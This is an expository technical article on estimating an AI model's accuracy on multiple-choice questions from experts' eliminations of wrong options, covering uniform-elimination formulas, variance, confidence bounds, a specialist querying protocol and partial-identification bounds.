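# Estimating a model's accuracy from expert judgments of which answers are wrong

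## What an elimination tells us about a model's answers

Developers and outside evaluators often measure an AI model by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the share for which it picks the correct option. Calculating accuracy requires an answer key that lists the correct option for every question. For some hard questions, no available expert can identify the correct option, but an expert may still be able to make an elimination, a judgment that a particular option is wrong. With enough eliminations, and some assumptions about how the experts made them, an evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy, or at least put a limit on it, without learning the correct answers.

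In an invented example, a patient has had swollen legs, breathlessness and fatigue for three months, and a question about the diagnosis has four options: heart failure, nephrotic syndrome (a kidney disorder), cirrhosis of the liver and an underactive thyroid. A cardiologist reads the test results and rules out heart failure, but stops there because telling the other three apart is work for a kidney, liver or hormone specialist. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a cardiologist in the same position, who can exclude cardiovascular disease but can't name the true disease.

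Suppose a cardiologist rules out "heart failure" as the answer to a question, leaving three options. If the cardiologist is right, a model that answered "heart failure" is wrong. If the model instead answered "cirrhosis", one of the remaining options, the elimination tells us much less about whether it was correct, because two of those three options are also wrong.

How much we learn when a model's answer survives an elimination, meaning that the expert struck out a different option, depends on the model's accuracy. Under uniform elimination, the expert is equally likely to strike out each wrong option. If a model guesses at random among four options, survival raises its chance of being right from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3. Yin and colleagues give the equivalent figure, a 2/3 chance that a surviving answer is wrong, but it applies only to random guessing. For a model that gets 80% of such questions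 right, survival raises the chance from 80% to about 86%, since 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 2/3) ≈ 0.86. In both cases a single surviving answer is weak evidence that the model is right, but eliminations become useful when an evaluator counts them over many questions.

### Labels and candidate sets

Machine-learning researchers call a statement that names the correct option an ordinary label. An answer key is a full set of ordinary labels. They call an elimination a complementary label, which names one option as wrong and leaves open which is right. The options that remain after one or more eliminations form a candidate set, or partial label. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) gives the basic assumption about candidate sets, which is that they contain the correct option. A cardiologist who ruled out heart failure when it was the correct answer would break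 that assumption.

For the patient above, the possible states of knowledge look like this:

| What the experts have established | Options left | Model that answered "heart failure" | Model that answered "cirrhosis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | unknown | unknown |
| Not heart failure | 3 | wrong | unknown |
| Neither heart failure nor thyroid | 2 | wrong | unknown |
| Nephrotic syndrome | 1 | wrong | wrong |

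Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, point out that a candidate set with one member is an ordinary label, and that a set containing every option is no label at all. With K options, a complementary label, which rules out one option, leaves K − 1 candidates, so it is the weakest partial label that carries any information. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, call it an "extreme case" of a partial label for this reason.

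How much less information an elimination carries than an ordinary label depends on K, the number of options. With two options, ruling one out identifies the other as correct, so an elimination is as informative as a label. With four equally likely options, a label carries 2 bits of information and an elimination about 0.4. With ten, a label carries about 3.3 bits and an elimination about 0.15. K − 1 different eliminations on the same question rule out every wrong option and so identify the correct answer.

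If each of the four specialists can reliably judge their own option, an evaluator can get a full answer key by sending every question to all four, which takes up to four consultations per question. Asking one specialist per question covers more questions with the same effort but provides less information about each.

### Why answer keys run out

Expertise narrows as problems get harder. Yin and colleagues base their argument on this, citing the specialties of cardiology and oncology and financial analysts who each cover a single industry. They also describe engineers looking for a fault in a large software product. No one engineer understands the whole system, but each may be able to confirm that the fault lies outside their own component. In all these settings, the knowledge needed to identify the answer is divided among experts who can each judge one option.

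Models have also caught up with the people who would write the answer keys. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on two private sets of science questions and compares their scores with those of people who have a PhD or equivalent professional experience. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that these experts score 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and that the best models have far surpassed the biologists. If an evaluator used one such biologist's answers as the key, a model that never made a mistake would agree with the key on only 38% of the questions, and the evaluator would record that as its accuracy.

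More recent comparisons come from medicine. Microsoft built a diagnostic system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. It correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who were free to look things up diagnosed about 36%, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October 2026 results. The gap was larger in an earlier round. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported up to 85%, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. In a separate study, published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues found that a model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at first triage in 67.1% of 76 emergency cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians. The researchers caution that this result covers only reasoning from text,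 according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

The Microsoft comparison is limited because its physicians were generalists, as the headline of Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, shows. A system can beat a generalist at naming the disease while a cardiologist remains the better judge of whether the heart is at fault. Elimination relies on the cardiologist's narrower advantage. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the paper behind the first round, also takes its cases from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, which end in a published diagnosis. A hospital has no established diagnosis to check answers against when nobody has identified a patient's illness.

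Some evaluators deliberately use questions without answer keys. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models quickly exhaust exam-style benchmarks. From roughly three million unanswered questions on the Stack Exchange websites, Nie and colleagues selected 500 that seemed hard, clear and answerable. Nobody could mark the answers automatically, so they built AI "validators", mainly to reject false answers before human experts review the rest. The validators reject whole answers to open-ended questions rather than striking out options, but both methods depend on refuting an answer being easier than confirming one. To measure how often the validators were right, Nie and colleagues needed true answers, so they had to borrow questions from another benchmark that had them. Testing eliminations also requires questions with known answers.

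On a four-option question, someone who knows nothing and picks at random will name the correct option 25% of the time and eliminate a wrong option 75% of the time. Random eliminations tell us nothing about a model's accuracy, because they rule out its answer 25% of the time however accurate it is. An expert's eliminations are therefore informative only if they are right clearly more than 75% of the time. Yin and colleagues reasonably expect specialists to do far better than that within their own field, but they did not measure this in their experiments, where they generated the eliminations from the answer keys of existing benchmarks.

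### Estimates, bounds and the errors in each

Suppose an evaluator has 100 four-option questions, and an expert has eliminated one option on each. The model chose the eliminated option on 7 questions, so the hit rate is 7%. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's accuracy from this rate.

Under uniform elimination, a wrong answer has a one in three chance of being eliminated, so 7 eliminated answers out of 100 point to about 21 errors and an accuracy of 79%. This point estimate, or single best figure, is unbiased if the eliminations are uniform and never remove a correct option, which means that it would match the true accuracy on average over repeated evaluations. The share of answers that survived, 93%, is a biased estimate of accuracy because wrong answers can survive too. Even if a model got every question wrong, about 67% of its answers would survive. Collecting more questions would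 make the survival rate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the model's true accuracy. Another 100 questions might produce 5 hits or 10, which would move the estimate to 85% or 70%. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, measures this scatter in percentage points. With an answer key and 79 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is about 4 points. The estimate from eliminations has a standard error of nearly 8 points, because the correction triples any random variation in the number of hits.

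A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy. Here the interval is about 71% to 87% with the key and about 64% to 94% with eliminations. Both intervals account only for chance in the draw. If the experts did not eliminate uniformly, the second interval can be in the wrong place, and its width will not reflect that error.

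An upper bound, a limit that accuracy cannot exceed under stated assumptions, needs fewer assumptions than a point estimate. If the seven eliminations that produced hits were correct, the model made at least seven errors and got at most 93 of these 100 questions right. The discarded figure of 93% is therefore a valid upper bound, however the experts chose which option to strike. If they struck out only absurd options that no serious model would pick, there would be almost no hits, and the point estimate would rise towards 100%, perhaps far above the truth. The upper bound would still hold, but it would also rise and give the evaluator almost no information. The bound has no sampling error for these 100 questions, but extending it to the larger pool they came from brings that error back. Cour and colleagues state the same relation in terms of mistakes, showing that the error rate observable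 with candidate sets never exceeds the real one.

### From cheaper labels to evaluation

The mathematics comes from earlier research on training classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, when the training labels are ambiguous. *Learning with Multiple Labels* (Jin and Ghahramani, 2002) studies training examples that each have several candidate labels, only one of which is correct, such as an image accompanied by a set of words. *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (Liu and Dietterich, 2014) lists three of the several names later used for this problem.

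Cour and colleagues trained a model to name characters in the television series *Lost*. A screenplay lists the characters in a scene but does not match names to faces, so each face had a set of candidate names. After training on these sets, the model had a 6% error rate when there were 8 possible names and 13% when there were 32. The candidate sets came from the screenplay, not from anyone eliminating wrong names. It helped that the combination of characters varied from scene to scene. If two characters had always appeared together, more footage would not have shown which name belonged to which face.

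Ishida and colleagues introduced elimination as a deliberate way to collect labels in 2017. They wanted to cut costs, because picking the right category from a long list is slow work for a paid annotator. They proposed drawing one category at random and asking whether the item belongs to it. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary one. They proved that, for certain loss functions, complementary labels alone allow an unbiased estimate of a classifier's expected loss, a measure of how badly it errs. In their experiments on handwritten digits, classifiers trained on complementary labels reached about 95% accuracy with three digits to tell apart, but between 56% and 59% with all ten. Some of the drop comes from the harder task, but each label also rules out a smaller share of the possibilities.

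Two years later, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, removed the restriction on how to measure loss. They also pointed out that an unbiased estimate from complementary labels could replace the usual check against held-out examples with true labels when choosing a classifier's settings and deciding when to stop training. They mention surveys on very private matters, where an organisation might never be able to collect true answers.

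That already amounts to evaluation without an answer key, and little had to change to apply it to finished language models. Yin and colleagues, two of whom had worked on both earlier papers, did so in 2025. They note that their accuracy formula is the 2019 result applied to plain right-or-wrong scoring, but they wanted it for a different reason. The earlier papers treat elimination mainly as a cheaper substitute for labels that people could have supplied, while the new one addresses questions for which no single expert can supply them. Their paper, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, was later a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

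The uniformity assumption has been used from the start. It holds when the category is drawn at random and the annotators answer correctly. Experts who choose which category to eliminate may not choose uniformly. In their August 2026 review, Wang and colleagues write that established training methods need either uniform eliminations or some ordinary labels to correct for non-uniform ones. They add that these conditions often fail in practice.

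## Theory: an accuracy estimate from one eliminated option per question

An evaluator can calculate a model's accuracy from its hit rate if they know how often experts eliminate the model's answer when it is wrong. Uniform elimination fixes this probability exactly. In the running example, a model answers 300 four-option questions. Experts eliminate one wrong option on each question, and on 20 questions they eliminate the one the model chose.

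### From hits to accuracy

A correct elimination never lands on a right answer, so every hit comes from a question the model got wrong. Under uniform elimination, the chance that the expert struck out the same wrong option as the model chose is 1/(K − 1), which is the one in three used earlier for four options. The hit rate is the error rate multiplied by this chance:

h = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives 1 − A = (K − 1)h, and so

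A = 1 − (K − 1)h

In the example, the error rate is 3 × 20/300 = 20%, so the accuracy is 80%. Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of q, the share of answers that are not eliminated. Because h = 1 − q, the formula becomes A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), which gives 3 × 280/300 − 2 = 0.80 in the example.

Each hit lowers the estimate by (K − 1)/n, where n is the number of eliminations. In the example, that is one percentage point. The estimate can't go above 100%, but it falls below zero if more than 1/(K − 1) of the answers are hits. This is only likely with a weak model and few questions. A model that guesses at random on 30 four-option questions gets a negative estimate about 11% of the time.

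Esponda derived the formula in *Negative Surveys* in 2006, before complementary labels existed, for surveys about private matters. A salary survey might list three income bands and ask each person to name, at random, a band they are *not* in. With t bands, the share of people in any one band is 1 minus (t − 1) times the share who ruled it out. The accuracy formula is the same, with questions in place of people and "the option the model chose" as one of the bands. The share of questions for which that option is correct is the model's accuracy.

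The same approach works for scores other than accuracy. Some models give a probability for each option, and an evaluator may want to penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The theorem that Ishida and colleagues proved in 2019 covers any such penalty. For each question, the evaluator adds up the penalties the model would receive if each option in turn were correct, then subtracts K − 1 times the penalty it would receive if the eliminated option were correct. Averaged over many questions, the result estimates the penalty that an answer key would have given. With right-or-wrong scoring, the result for each question is K − 1 if the model chose the eliminated option and zero otherwise, which gives the accuracy formula again.

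### What the eliminations must satisfy

Uniform elimination is sufficient for the formula to hold, but not necessary. Let r be the share of the model's wrong answers that the eliminations hit. If experts never eliminate a correct option, the hit rate is h = (1 − A)r, however they choose among the wrong options. For any model that makes mistakes, the formula therefore gives the true accuracy on average exactly when r = 1/(K − 1), the rate expected if experts chose uniformly at random among the wrong options.

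Suppose the model in the example gets 60 of the 300 questions wrong. If experts tend to eliminate the most tempting wrong option, and the model tends to choose it too, the eliminations might hit half of the model's errors. The evaluator would then count 30 hits and estimate an accuracy of 70%. If experts prefer to eliminate absurd options, they might hit only a sixth of the errors, and the resulting 10 hits would give an estimate of 90%. Because r depends on the model as well as the experts, the same eliminations can give a good estimate for one model and a bad one for another. If the eliminated option is drawn uniformly from the wrong options, independently of the model's answer, r is 1/(K − 1) for every model.

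Shuffling the options is not enough to ensure uniformity. Yin and colleagues define uniformity by position, so that given where the correct option is, each other position is equally likely to be the eliminated one. An expert who always eliminates the silliest option on a shuffled list would meet this definition, because that option lands in each position equally often. Yet the eliminated option would never be a competent model's answer. Uniformity has to hold within each question, over the content of the options. Ishida and colleagues stated this stronger condition in 2019. The labelling procedure of Yin and colleagues also meets it, because it picks the wrong option at random. They warn that asking people for the most plausible wrong option would break the assumption.

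Esponda also considered it safer to build the random choice into a survey, because people may lean towards certain answers, for instance when they recognise a name. One of the paper's designs shows each person two options drawn at random and has them toss a coin to choose between the two if they could rule out both. With four options, each wrong option then has between a 1/6 and a 1/2 chance of elimination, even if people ignore the coin. (The paper prints an upper limit of 1/3, but its formula leads to 1/2.) Experts could use this design only if they could reject at least one of any two options.

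An evaluator who knew r could drop the uniformity assumption and estimate accuracy as 1 − h/r. But measuring r requires questions with known answers, and Wang and colleagues describe the same obstacle in training.

### How many eliminations replace an answer key

If the questions are independent draws from a larger pool, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The variance of the hit rate is h(1 − h)/n. The estimate multiplies the hit rate by K − 1, which multiplies the variance by (K − 1)². Substituting (1 − A)/(K − 1) for h gives the form that Yin and colleagues report:

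variance = (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n

For the 300 questions, the variance is 2.8 × 0.2 / 300, which gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. With an answer key, the variance would be A(1 − A)/n and the standard error would be 2.3 points.

The variance of the estimate from eliminations is the sum of two parts. The first, A(1 − A)/n, comes from chance in which questions were drawn, and would remain even with an answer key. The second, (K − 2)(1 − A)/n, comes from chance in which wrong option the expert struck out, and makes up about 71% of the total in the example. For an evaluator who cares only about these 300 questions, only the second part matters, and the standard error is 3.7 points, whereas an answer key would give the exact accuracy.

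The random choice of option adds noise only on questions the model got wrong, so the estimate is more precise for more accurate models. With 300 four-option questions, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 2.2 at 95%.

Dividing one variance by the other shows how many eliminations it takes to match the precision of one ordinary label: 1 + (K − 2)/A. At 80% accuracy and four options this is 3.5, so 1,050 eliminations do the work of 300 ordinary labels. The ratio rises quickly with the number of options:

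| Options (K) | Model at 50% accuracy | Model at 80% | Model at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 9.4 |

Eliminating K − 1 different options on the same question is equivalent to giving it an ordinary label. When each elimination is on a different question, it takes more than K − 1 of them to match one ordinary label, unless the model makes no mistakes or there are only two options.

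The ratio and the variance both depend on the accuracy the evaluator is trying to estimate. Yin and colleagues suggest getting a rough value from a small set of ordinary labels. Without that value, an evaluator can plan for the lowest plausible accuracy, where the estimate is least precise. For a model that might be only 70% accurate, the evaluator would need about 1,250 eliminations on four-option questions to get within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

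### Guarantees and confidence intervals

In the example, the usual 95% confidence interval is ±8.5 points. It relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that the error in the estimate follows a bell curve. The approximation improves as the sample grows, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed at any particular sample size. Yin and colleagues therefore prove limits on the error that hold for any number of eliminations.

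The simpler of these uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of quantities that lie between 0 and 1. If δ is the probability of failure that the evaluator will accept, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the accuracy estimate is no larger than

(K − 1) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

In the example, with δ = 0.05, the limit is ±23.5 points. It is this wide because it doesn't use the observed hit rate of 7% and has to cover the worst case, in which half of the answers are hits.

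Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved an inequality that does use the spread in the data. Yin and colleagues apply it to get the limit

(K − 1) × [ √( 2q(1 − q) ln(4/δ) / (n − 1) ) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)) ]

The first term contributes 12.8 points in the example. The second, which allows for error in estimating the variance from the sample, adds 10.3, for a total of ±23.1 points. The second term shrinks faster as the sample grows. With 1,050 eliminations and the same hit rate, this limit would be ±9.8 points and Hoeffding's would be ±12.6. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) offers a refinement, but using it would not change much, since the paper finds that the 2009 interval is only about 11% longer than necessary in large samples.

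Yin and colleagues let the evaluator use whichever limit is smaller. Strictly, when the choice is made after seeing the data, the guarantee can fail if either limit fails, so each limit should be computed with δ/2. This widens the margin in the example to about ±26 points.

These limits apply to any quantity between 0 and 1, but a question can only produce a hit or no hit, so an evaluator can instead calculate an interval for the hit rate from the binomial distribution. The standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, includes every hit rate that a statistical test would not reject given the data. For 20 hits in 300 questions, it runs from 4.1% to 10.1%. Applying A = 1 − 3h to both ends gives an accuracy between 69.7% and 87.6%. This method also guarantees that at least 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value.

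| Method | 95% interval for accuracy | Guaranteed at any sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 56.5% to 100% | yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 56.9% to 100% | yes |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 69.7% to 87.6% | yes |
| Wilson | 69.8% to 86.9% | no |
| Normal approximation | 71.5% to 88.5% | no |

For plain accuracy there is little reason to use the first two. The Wilson interval in the table is an approximation that works better than the normal one in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend it over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. In their simulated evaluations with known accuracies, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time when there were 100 questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with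 fewer than 100 items and warns against another common method, the bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the data.

The normal approximation is least accurate when the rate is close to zero, as a strong model's hit rate will be. If the model in the example had no hits, the normal interval would shrink to a single point at 100%, while the exact interval would run from 96.3% to 100%.

All of these intervals assume that eliminations hit wrong answers at the chance rate and that the questions are independent. Independence is doubtful if several questions concern the same patient or passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals had the wrong coverage in small sets of grouped questions, even after the usual correction for grouping.

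### The specialist protocol

An evaluator can make eliminations uniform by not letting the expert choose which option to judge. Yin and colleagues do this with a specialist protocol, which adapts the random yes-or-no question that Ishida and colleagues proposed for paid annotators in 2017. Each option is assigned to one specialist. For each question, the evaluator draws one of the K options at random with equal probability and asks its specialist whether that option is the answer. A "yes" is an ordinary label, and a "no" is a complementary one. For example, if the evaluator draws heart failure, the question goes to the cardiologist.

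The eliminations are uniform because each option has the same 1/K chance of being drawn. If the specialists answer correctly, a "no" means that the drawn option is one of the K − 1 wrong ones, each equally likely.

The draw also makes the "yes" and "no" answers two random samples of the same set of questions. The specialist says "yes" only when the draw falls on the correct option, which has a 1/K chance for every question, regardless of its difficulty or whether the model got it right. Accuracy on the "yes" questions is therefore an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, and so is the estimate from hits on the "no" questions. This would not be true if specialists volunteered the answer whenever they knew it, because the questions with ordinary labels would then be easier and the model would probably do better on them. The samples would also be unrepresentative if an evaluator asked the cardiologist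 more often because cardiologists were easier to book, since too many of the "yes" questions would be about hearts.

The number of "yes" answers is a useful check on the experts, though it contains no information about the model. Out of 400 queries on four-option questions, about 100 should be "yes", give or take 17. If only 70 are, the experts are probably rejecting some correct options.

The protocol requires experts to be able to confirm an option as well as rule it out. The cardiologist, for example, must be able to confirm heart failure. Some specialists may only be able to say "no" or "I can't rule it out". If they say the latter exactly when their option is correct, the evaluator loses the ordinary labels but can still use the "no" answers. If they also say it on hard questions where their option is wrong, the "no" sample will be missing those questions and the estimate will tend to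 be too high. Yin and colleagues mention uncertain answers as a problem that may arise in practice, and suggest treating them as a kind of noise.

### Combining "yes" and "no" answers

Consider 400 queries about a model with 80% accuracy. On average they produce 100 "yes" answers and 300 "no" answers. The ordinary labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 4.0 points, and the eliminations alone give one of 4.3 points. Averaging the two estimates is better than using either, and the best average gives more weight to the more precise one. Yin and colleagues call this inverse-variance weighting. The weight on the ordinary-label estimate is

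w = variance from eliminations / (variance from ordinary labels + variance from eliminations)

In this case w is 0.54, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points.

Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood estimate, the accuracy A that makes the observed counts most probable. The number of right answers among the "yes" questions is binomial with probability A, and the number of surviving answers among the "no" questions is binomial with probability (A + K − 2)/(K − 1). Maximising the product of the probabilities of the two counts over A gives a quadratic equation, so the evaluator can calculate the estimate directly.

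Suppose the model is right on 83 of the 100 "yes" questions and has 22 hits on the 300 "no" questions. The separate accuracy estimates are 83% and 78%. Combining them by inverse-variance weighting gives 81.0%, and maximum likelihood gives 80.7%. Yin and colleagues prove that the two methods agree closely in large samples.

The small gap comes from the weights. The true variances depend on the unknown accuracy, so the evaluator has to estimate them from the data. At accuracies like these, whichever sample gives the higher accuracy also appears to have a smaller variance, so it gets too much weight and pushes the combined estimate slightly upwards. If the evaluator calculates both variances from the same assumed accuracy of 80%, the weighted estimate is also 80.7%. Yin and colleagues note that the weighted estimate is strictly unbiased only if the weight comes from separate data, although this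 bias disappears as the samples grow.

Under the normal approximation, the combined estimate for the 400 queries is accurate to ±5.8 points at 95% confidence. The guaranteed margins are again much wider. One is about ±20 points and holds for any weight, even one estimated from the same data. Another is about ±10 points if the true accuracy is 80%, but it requires the evaluator to fix the weight in advance.

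### Asking about the model's own answer

If the model has already answered, the evaluator could skip the random draw and send each question to the specialist for the option the model chose. This shows whether each answer is right, so the accuracy estimate is as precise as one from an answer key. For 400 queries at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the random protocol. Yin and colleagues do not make this comparison. It and the other figures in this subsection were derived here from their formulas.

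Most random queries are about an option that the model didn't choose. On average, the 400 queries divide up like this:

| Option drawn | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 80 ("yes") | 20 ("no", a hit) |
| The correct option, when the model chose another | – | 20 ("yes") |
| A wrong option that the model did not choose | 240 ("no") | 40 ("no") |

Only 120 of the 400 random queries show whether the model was right. On the other 280 questions the model's answer survives, and the evaluator can't tell the 240 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. A direct check shows whether the model was right on all 400. Matching its precision would take about 860 random queries, because the ratio of the two variances is K(A + K − 2)/(KA + K − 2), or 2.15. With ten options and the same accuracy, the ratio is 5.5. A direct check also doesn't rely on uniform elimination, though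 both methods need specialists who judge their own option correctly.

The direct check is therefore statistically better for a single model that has already answered the questions. Random eliminations make sense when the evaluator has to collect labels before the model exists. For example, a panel of specialists could label questions in spring for a model released in autumn, when the panel may no longer be available.

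The evaluator can also reuse random eliminations for any number of models, but this is an advantage only if the evaluator can't go back to the specialists. Direct checks on a model with 80% accuracy confirm the correct answer to 320 of the 400 questions, and those answers can be used to grade every later model. The other 80 questions have three options left, so finding each answer takes at most two more queries. The evaluator would have a complete answer key after at most 560 queries, fewer than the 860 random queries needed to match direct checks on one model. If the specialists are no longer available, the 80 "no" answers are a poor basis for judging a second model, because they eliminate only the first model's mistakes. A model that makes similar mistakes would choose eliminated options more often than it would if the options had been eliminated at random.

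The remaining reason to use the random protocol is to keep experts from knowing what the model answered. In a direct check, an expert who understands the procedure knows that every query is about the model's choice. If the model has a good reputation, the expert may give it the benefit of the doubt, especially after answering "yes" four times out of five. Under the random protocol, only one query in four should get a "yes", and the query reveals nothing about the model. An evaluator who wants most of the precision of direct checks could mix in enough random queries that experts can't tell which options the model chose.

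## Theory: bounds when eliminations are not random or not always right

The accuracy formula assumes that experts eliminate the model's wrong answers at the chance rate and never eliminate a correct option. An evaluator who doubts either assumption can still bound the model's accuracy. The width of the bounds depends on what the evaluator knows about the experts.

### Limits from the candidate sets alone

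Suppose experts have eliminated as many options as they could on each of 300 four-option questions. Some candidate sets are down to one option and others still have three, but every set contains the correct one. The evaluator then looks up where the model's answers fall:

| The model's answer is | Questions | The model is |
|---|---|---|
| outside the candidate set | 40 | wrong |
| the only option left | 95 | right |
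| in the set with other options | 165 | right or wrong |

The model got at least 95 questions right and at most 260, so its accuracy is between 31.7% and 86.7%. The upper limit is the covering rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer lies in the candidate set. Neither limit depends on how the experts chose what to eliminate. The limits can't be tightened without further information, because the model's answer to each of the 165 open questions could be right or wrong.

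Economists and statisticians call a quantity like this partially identified, meaning that the data confine it to a range and that more data of the same kind would not shrink the range to a point. The range is especially wide when there is only one elimination per question. If a question has three or more options, one elimination always leaves at least two possible answers, so the lower limit is zero. In the running example of 20 hits on 300 questions, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 93.3%. To raise the lower limit, the evaluator needs either more eliminations per question or some knowledge of how the experts choose.

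### The ambiguity degree

The covering rate is too high as a measure of accuracy because some wrong answers stay in the candidate set. If a wrong answer could stay with a probability of at most γ, then

covering rate − A ≤ (1 − A)γ

Cour and colleagues introduced γ as the ambiguity degree, the highest probability with which any wrong option on any question stays in the candidate set. The inequality comes from a proof by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, who wanted to choose between trained classifiers without true labels. Rearranging it gives a lower limit on accuracy:

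A ≥ (covering rate − γ) / (1 − γ)

Liu and Dietterich state the same relation in terms of mistakes. Each mistake has at least a 1 − γ chance of falling outside the candidate set, so the true error rate is at most h/(1 − γ). For 20 hits on 300 questions, the lower limit on accuracy is 66.7% if γ is 0.8 and 33.3% if γ is 0.9. Once γ exceeds 0.933, the limit is below zero and is uninformative.

Under uniform elimination of one option, every wrong option stays with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), so this is the value of γ. Because no wrong option is more or less likely to stay than another, the inequality becomes an equality. Substituting 1 − h for the covering rate gives

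A = (K − 1)(1 − h) − (K − 2) = 1 − (K − 1)h

which is the point estimate from the previous section. With four options γ is 2/3, and the 20 hits again give 80%. Cour and colleagues also show that uniform choice has the smallest ambiguity degree of any way to leave a fixed number of options. With single eliminations, the lower limit can therefore never be higher than the point estimate.

The difficulty is that γ describes the worst case. If there is one wrong option on one question that no expert would ever strike out, γ is 1 and the limit disappears. The eliminations themselves don't reveal this, because seeing it requires knowing which options are wrong. Liu and Dietterich note that such an option does no harm if the model never chooses it. They replace γ with a weaker condition on the ratio of observable mistakes to real ones. For a single model, this is the share r of its wrong answers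 that the eliminations hit. An evaluator who can guarantee a minimum and a maximum for r gets a limit on each side:

1 − h/r(min) ≤ A ≤ 1 − h/r(max)

Esponda's two-option survey design offers such a guarantee, because it gives every wrong option between a 1/6 and a 1/2 chance of elimination. A hit rate of 6.7% then puts accuracy between 60% and 86.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the hit rate widens the range to between about 39% and 92%. The range is wide, but it doesn't require experts to choose at random.

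Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that if every wrong option has the same probability of remaining after elimination, the model with the higher expected covering rate is also the more accurate one. An evaluator who only wants to rank two models therefore doesn't need to know that probability. The ranking can be wrong when the probabilities differ. If eliminations rule out half the errors of a model with 80% accuracy and a sixth of the errors of a model with 70% accuracy, the covering rates are 90% and 95%, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

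Wang, Wu and colleagues also propose a measure that uses the model's own confidence. Suppose a model gives cirrhosis a probability of 60%, heart failure 20% and the other two diagnoses 10% each. If a cardiologist rules out heart failure, cirrhosis has 60 of the remaining 80 percentage points, so the model scores 0.75 on this question. If the model's answer is ruled out, it scores zero. The average score equals the accuracy if the model's probabilities are right and if the experts were equally likely to leave the same set of candidates whichever of them was correct. The first condition comes close to assuming what an evaluator is trying to measure. A model that always puts 99% on its answer would score at least 0.99 on every question where that answer wasn't ruled out, however often it was wrong.

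### Several eliminations per question

Experts can often rule out more than one option. If they eliminate m different wrong options on each question, chosen uniformly, they hit a wrong answer with probability m/(K − 1). The hit rate, now the share of questions on which any of the m eliminations struck the model's answer, gives

1 − A = (K − 1)h / m

and the variance of the estimate is

(1 − A) × ((K − 1)/m − (1 − A)) / n

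where n is the number of questions. For ten options and a model with 80% accuracy:

| Eliminations per question (m) | n × variance | Standard error, 300 questions | Standard error, 900 eliminations in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 7.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 0.56 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 0.32 | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 9 | 0.16 | 2.3 points | 4.0 points |

Nine eliminations leave one option, so the last row has the same precision as an answer key. In the last column, the total number of eliminations is fixed and the number of questions they cover varies. Precision hardly changes, but it is slightly higher when the eliminations are concentrated on fewer questions. Since an expert has to read each question only once, asking for several eliminations at a time will often take less of the expert's time for the same precision.

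The formula is a special case of a result in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020), which extended the training method of Ishida and colleagues to several eliminations per question. The paper's estimate also allows the number of eliminations to vary between questions. With right-or-wrong scoring, each hit counts as (K − 1)/m errors, where m is the number of options eliminated on that question. With ten options, a hit among three eliminations counts as three errors and a hit among nine counts as one. If there are 14 hits on 200 questions with three eliminations and 18 hits on 100 questions with nine, the estimate is 14 × 3 + 18 = 60 errors in 300 questions, or 80% accuracy.

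This weighting remains valid if experts eliminate more options on easy questions, as long as they eliminate at least one option on every question and choose uniformly at random among the wrong ones. Dropping the questions where they could not eliminate any option would probably leave an easier set and make the model look more accurate.

Feng and colleagues describe a way to collect such sets without letting the annotator choose them. A computer draws a random group of options, and the annotator says whether the correct one is among them. A "no" eliminates the whole group. As in the specialist protocol, the random draw makes the "no" answers a fair sample of the questions. For specialists, this would work only if one person could judge every option in the group.

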